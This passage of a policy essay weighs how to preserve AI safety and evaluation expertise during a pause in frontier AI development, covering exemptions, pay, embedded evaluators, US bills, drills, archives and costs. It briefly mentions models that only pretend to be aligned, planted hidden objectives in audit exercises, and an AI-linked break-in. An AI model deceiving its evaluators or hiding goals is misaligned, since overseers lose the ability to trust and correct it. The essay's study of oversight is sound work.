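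A walkout by AI researchers would resemble the pause on a few experiments that Paul Berg's letter called for in 1974, except that the biologists kept their jobs and the AI researchers could lose theirs. Staff on American work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and Chinese researchers might face pressure from their government.

The proposer was looking for someone else to run the survey, and there is no sign that it has taken place. So nobody knows how many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would stop work themselves. A survey might overstate the number, since Levine's scientists, like the Russian ones, were more likely to say they might move than to move.

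### One country or all of them

If only one country restricted AI, its researchers could work with people elsewhere. Vakili and colleagues' figures for stem cell research show how much this depends on the type of restriction. Their study compared the United States, which limited federal funding, with ten countries that had tighter constraints (typically a legal ban) and 34 that had more flexible rules. The table gives each group's share of the world's stem cell papers from the late 1990s to 2010.

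| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Countries with restrictive rules had a share of human embryonic stem cell research only about two-fifths as large as their share of other stem cell research. The United States limited funding but lost no share overall, partly because its scientists could use state and private money. Almost 30 per cent of the American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with flexible rules. A national ban on frontier AI training would be more like the legal bans on stem cell research than the American funding limits, so researchers would find it harder to get round.

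Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described regenerative medicine as a good field to enter because the United States was holding back. Other governments might likewise see an opportunity in an American AI halt and try to recruit the people it put out of work.

Those people might be willing to go. Roughly two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that China's appeal to American biomedical researchers was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora. If AI researchers are similar, China would attract few Americans but could attract many of its own graduates. The 60-day visa rule could even force out some who wanted to stay.

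Safety researchers would have less need to emigrate than capability researchers, since their work would mostly remain legal at home. They might be able to study new foreign models without moving. After the Super Collider was cancelled, leadership in particle physics passed to CERN in Europe, but the United States kept many of its experts. Nearly 1,500 American scientists, most of them based at American universities, later worked on the detectors of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. American evaluators could work on foreign models from home in a similar way only if foreign developers gave them access and American law allowed them to help.

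A worldwide halt would close all these routes except covert projects. Researchers would then have to choose between staying in AI safety to work on frozen models and changing field, and the choice would depend mostly on what employers at home could offer. About half of the Super Collider's physicists left their field. If the same share of safety staff at frontier developers left AI safety, the field would lose 7 per cent of its people on McAleese's count of those staff, or 21 per cent on Olson's. These estimates are probably too high for a short halt, because safety researchers would still have models to study, while the physicists' collider was never finished. In a long halt without secure funding, the loss could be larger, since university and non-profit researchers might leave too.

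## Ways to keep safety expertise through a slowdown, and what they cost

Safety researchers would be more likely to stay in the field through a halt if someone paid them and gave them work that kept their skills up. Most ways to do this come from shutdowns in other fields, so the claim that they would work in AI is an inference. The exception is embedded evaluation, which began in autumn 2026 and puts outsiders inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff.

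### Permission to work on frozen models

The simplest way to keep safety researchers in practice is to let them keep using the strongest existing models. The law imposing a halt could exempt approved safety teams so they could run these models, study their internals and retrain them within limits. An exemption would slow the loss of skills, but it wouldn't stop anyone from leaving for better pay.

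Retraining is the part most likely to need an exemption. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that all frontier developers should pause whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. Developers would stop all training of that model and similar ones, including fine-tuning. During the pause, staff would contain the model, guard it against theft, find out why it had failed its tests and make it safer. But one suggested way of making it safer is fine-tuning, so the ban on training would need an exception for safety work. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in public use, so university and non-profit researchers could lose the models they were studying unless the exemption covered them too.

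Officials would have to approve whole research programmes, because nobody could review every experiment in advance. Fifty officials at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, which is little compared with what researchers would spend on computing power.

The main danger is that companies would relabel capability research as safety research to qualify for the exemption. A regulator could make each team test a model's general ability before and after retraining, and lock away any version that had improved by more than a set amount. That limit would also catch some honest alignment work.

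### Retention pay and lost shares

Retention pay prevents departures but doesn't keep people in practice. Among the paramedics in Mississippi, departures did about twice as much damage as lack of practice.

Fully compensating staff for the fall in the value of their shares would be very expensive. Anthropic's listing valued the average employee's equity at $43.9 million. If a halt cut that by 80 per cent, each person would lose about $35 million on paper, and making up the loss for 100 safety staff would cost $3.5 billion. It would be cheaper just to match what staff could earn elsewhere. In the earlier example of a researcher on OpenAI's average London package, an investment firm was offering £400,000 a year more than OpenAI could pay after its shares fell. Covering that gap for all 373 safety staff in Olson's estimate would cost about £150 million a year.

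The timing of a bonus can also affect evaluators' independence. Evaluators who received one when development resumed would gain from calling the next model safe, and evaluators whose bonus ended with the halt would gain from prolonging it. Paying on fixed dates, whether or not the halt had ended, would avoid both problems. Company shares already give evaluators a reason to call the next model safe, so a government that replaced those shares with cash would make evaluators more independent as well as more likely to stay.

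Pay could still fail to retain the people who matter most, because many of them are already rich. It could also retain people whose skills have faded, and it is hard to stop once it starts, as happened with the grants to former Soviet weapons scientists.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step in his plan for pacing AI, and committed Anthropic to them without waiting for its rivals. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

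EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should understand how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to be aligned.

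OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. He thinks OpenAI chose well, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have only 12 people in total, but they are getting experience that few outsiders have had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can watch such behaviour emerge during training.

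A halt would leave embedded evaluators with no new frontier training to watch, but they could still study frozen models and how the company used them. They could also check that the company had stopped training, which would give a government a reason to pay them for as long as the halt lasted.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in AI companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. The public may also learn little from them. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted METR's report, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

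An evaluator can also lose its independence if an AI developer buys it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If a halt reduced evaluators' incomes, they would find such offers harder to refuse.

### Public institutes and shared funding

Anthropic is paying for its own evaluation but thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid a levy on the use of existing models, the fund would still have income after training stopped.

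A public institute can offer a salary that doesn't depend on the fortunes of AI companies, although it may pay much less. But an administration could put pressure on the institute's evaluators, whether it wanted a halt to end or to continue. The main American institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

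Spreading evaluators among several employers would reduce the damage if one employer failed. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Together, these governments could employ far more evaluators than one federal office, but at first they would compete for the same few specialists.

### What three American bills would do for evaluators

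*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. All three would create work for evaluators, but only the SAFE AI Act would clearly make them government staff.

| Bill | Who would evaluate | What it would mean for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Developers would have to hire auditors and could pay them |
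| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Demand would come from a rule that new models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Public jobs, though most of the law would take effect after 18 months |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed staffing rules. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would need experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. Separate licensed organisations would assess whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate. Applicants for a licence would have to list their staff's technical qualifications.

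A new under secretary of commerce would issue the licences, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gave this official no budget, no special power to hire and little power to charge fees. The office might therefore struggle to recruit anyone, while the private auditors it judges would have a source of income. An earlier proposal would have authorised $100 million a year for the existing federal centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to put that centre into law and authorise its funding.

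The July text has another weakness that would matter only in a long halt. A company counts as "very large" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, a category that includes security and evaluation. A company that stopped training could fall below the spending threshold within three years. It would then no longer need the licensed assessors, even if millions of people still used its models. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to keep the assessors in work.

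In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for a law to put independent monitors in all AI companies. The MONITOR Act, which he later introduced on 3 December, relies on outside organisations, but a licensing office would still need its own experts to judge their reports.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), gives no figure for staff or funding. The 18-month delay would leave time to train people. Developers may start hiring sooner, because a White House task force has given them until 31 December to engage outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

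None of the bills is designed to preserve expertise. Much of the work they create depends on a steady supply of new models, so a halt would reduce demand for evaluators just when a government most needed to keep them.

### Retraining capability researchers

Retraining adds people to the field instead of keeping those already there. The number of experienced safety researchers limits how fast it can train people, as RAND found with submarine designers. Suppose a third of the 604 people in McAleese's count, about 200, each spent a quarter of their time for a year supervising two former capability researchers. The field would gain 400 people a year and lose 50 researcher-years of safety research. Paying the trainees would cost $100 million at $250,000 each, or $600 million at $1.5 million each.

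In a one-year pause, the trainees would finish just as development resumed, so they would be more useful in jobs close to their old ones, such as running large experiments designed by safety researchers. A longer halt would justify full retraining, but the retraining would also keep thousands of people practiced in skills useful to a covert project.

### Drills

In a drill, a team would do the whole job on a model it had never seen. Organisers would first train several faults into the model and seal a list of them. The team would have a month to test the model, protect it from colleagues trying to steal it, remove the faults it found, and report whether the model was fit for use. The organisers would then open the list and compare it with the team's report.

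Anthropic tried part of this in 2025, when some of its researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and four teams searched for it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

Drills keep people in practice and measure their skill. A team that found eight faults in ten last year and five in ten this year may be losing skill. Two month-long drills a year would take about 17 per cent of everyone's working time, or about 100 researcher-years a year across 604 people.

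Organisers can only plant faults they have thought of, and teams may learn the organisers' habits. Rehearsing for a model stronger than any in existence is even harder. A partial solution is to train each year's recruits on weaker models and keep them away from the strongest frozen one until they qualify. Working with it would then be much like evaluating a new generation of models, and the organisers could see how well the recruits coped with the jump. This would work only once for each recruit, and it would not work for veterans because they already know the model.

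### Passing on what people know

To limit what nuclear plants lose when an expert leaves, the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that they begin by ranking posts. Managers give each post two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon its holder is likely to leave and one for how hard the holder's knowledge would be to replace. They then multiply the scores and act immediately if the result is 20 or more. The first score depends mostly on retirement dates in the nuclear industry, but in AI safety it would have to reflect job offers. If two investment firms were recruiting a 32-year-old who had built the only tool for reading a certain model's internals, that person might score 5 × 5, or 25.

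The next step is to interview the people in the high-scoring posts and have someone shadow them. Experts are poor at listing everything they know, so it helps to ask about specific cases, such as the last time a test result looked fine and turned out to be wrong. A colleague who sits beside the expert for a few weeks will also notice habits the expert would not think to mention.

The team then records its decisions and failures, including which approaches it abandoned and why. Without this record, a newcomer may spend a year learning the same things again.

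Finally, a newcomer tries to repeat a piece of the work from the records alone, while the expert is still there to help. Every question the newcomer has to ask reveals a gap in the records. The team fills the gaps and tries again with someone else. This step is the most valuable because it can expose things even the expert doesn't know. For example, the people who made Fogbank didn't know that it depended on an impurity, so interviewing them would not have revealed this, but trying to make a fresh batch in the 1990s might have.

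If a tenth of the field's posts scored highly and each needed six months of combined work from the expert, the interviewer and the newcomer, the exercise would take about 30 person-years and cost between $7.5 million and $45 million, depending on pay. This is the cheapest option here apart from the legal exemption, and it would work better during a halt than before one, since records of a frozen model don't go out of date. But it can't replace practice, as the weapons designer who tried to write a textbook found.

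### What an archive would hold

Records also need safe storage, especially if the company that made them closes. OpenAI has agreed to show its assessors saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, and technical documents. An archive would need much the same material, plus reports of failures.

| Contents | Use to later researchers | Use to a thief |
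|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Rerunning old experiments | A frontier model without the cost of training it |
| Training data, code and logs | Tracing where a fault began | Instructions for building another |
| Evaluation suites and past scores | Comparing a new model with old ones | A way to train a model to pass the tests |
| Incident reports and failed experiments | Recognising a fault when it returns | Methods for getting past safeguards |

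Theft is a serious risk because the most valuable item, the model itself, fits on a portable drive. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. An archive that held every company's models in one place would be the best target for a covert project. It would be safer to leave each model at a separate guarded site, keep the training instructions somewhere else, and require several people to unlock anything. But each precaution would also make the archive harder for honest researchers to use.

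An archive can also become unusable without anyone noticing. After twenty years, the chips and software that ran a model may have disappeared, leaving four terabytes of numbers that nobody can run. Someone would have to keep old machines working or adapt the models to new ones every few years. People may also not know where to look. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has studied this problem for underground waste stores, whose records have to outlast everyone who built them. It recommends a short summary for general readers and a set of essential records for specialists.

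### Requalification before development resumes

Alaga and Schuett would let developers resume only once they had met certain safety thresholds. Those thresholds apply to models and precautions, but after a long halt someone should also test the people who decide whether a model has met them.

American reactor operators whose licences have become inactive must work at least 40 hours under supervision before they return to the controls. At the end of a worldwide AI halt, nobody who had obeyed it would have the recent experience to supervise others, so the field would have to requalify in steps. If developers resumed one at a time, several teams could separately predict what the first new model would be able to do and how it might misbehave. Teams that predicted badly would practise more before anyone took the next step.

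Requalification would prolong a pause. Four steps of three months each would double the length of a one-year pause but add only 5 per cent to a twenty-year one. Impatient developers might also turn requalification into a formality.

In the current bills, the closest thing to a measure for keeping safety expertise is a clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. It would require the under secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology had made the assessor's methods obsolete. That would remove assessors who had fallen behind, but it wouldn't train replacements.

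### An illustrative budget

The table shows the estimated cost of keeping the whole technical field at work for a year. It uses two headcounts, McAleese's 604 and the 892 reached by adding Olson's company figure. It also uses two pay levels, $250,000 and $1.5 million. The second is roughly what the researcher on OpenAI's London package would earn after the fall in the shares. Each person gets year-round use of sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unsupervised, at $2.50 per chip per hour. The field also shares ten large experiments a year at $30 million each. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the totals leave out offices, managers and taxes.

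| | 604 people, lower pay | 604 people, higher pay | 892 people, lower pay | 892 people, higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $151m | $906m | $223m | $1,338m |
| Chips for daily work | $211m | $211m | $312m | $312m |
| Large experiments | $300m | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| Total | $662m | $1,417m | $835m | $1,950m |

The highest total is less than half of what the United States expected to spend each year on Stockpile Stewardship in the late 1990s. Anthropic could cover that total for a year with 1.5 per cent of the money it had on hand when it filed its prospectus. The $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest would cover pay and chips for 604 people at the lower pay level, but not the large experiments.

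The $100 million a year in the earlier House proposal would pay for about 167 people and their chips at the lower pay level, or 54 at the higher. Over twenty years, with no growth in the field and no inflation, the full budget would come to between $13 billion and $39 billion. A rich government could afford that, but it would have to keep paying through about five presidential terms for a field that might have produced nothing the public could see.

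### One year or twenty

Which options are worth paying for depends on how long the halt lasts. If 10 per cent of the field left each year, about 544 of the original 604 people would remain after one year and about 73 after twenty. To keep the field the same size over those twenty years, employers would need to hire about 1,200 replacements.

| Option | Loss it prevents | In a one-year pause | In a twenty-year halt |
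|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for frozen models | Lack of practice | Needed from the first day | Needed throughout, though the models have less left to teach |
| Retention pay | Departures | Good value | Useful early on, but most careers turn over anyway |
| Embedded evaluators and public institutes | Departures and loss of access | Extend existing contracts | Need funding fixed in law |
| Retraining | Shortage of people | Only for work close to the old job | One large intake, then ordinary recruitment |
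| Drills | Lack of practice and unnoticed decline | One before resuming | Two a year |
| Interviews and records | Knowledge that leaves with a person | Only the riskiest posts | Most posts, within the first few years |
| Archive | Lost models and records | Companies' own storage may do | Guarded sites and machines that still work |
| Requalification | Approval by people out of practice | A few weeks | A year or more, in steps |

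For a one-year pause, the exemption and some retention pay would probably provide most of the benefit. Companies could arrange both in advance. Alaga and Schuett relay similar advice that developers should plan which other projects would use their computing power if a pause began. A company could give its safety teams priority.

A twenty-year halt would need something closer to a profession, with secure public posts, teachers, regular drills and examinations. Retention pay would help little over that length of time, because most of the people deciding whether to resume would have joined after the halt began. Interviews and shadowing would be most useful in the first few years, while the people who have trained and tested frontier models are still there to question, so a government would do better to fund them before the archive's last guarded site, which could be built later.
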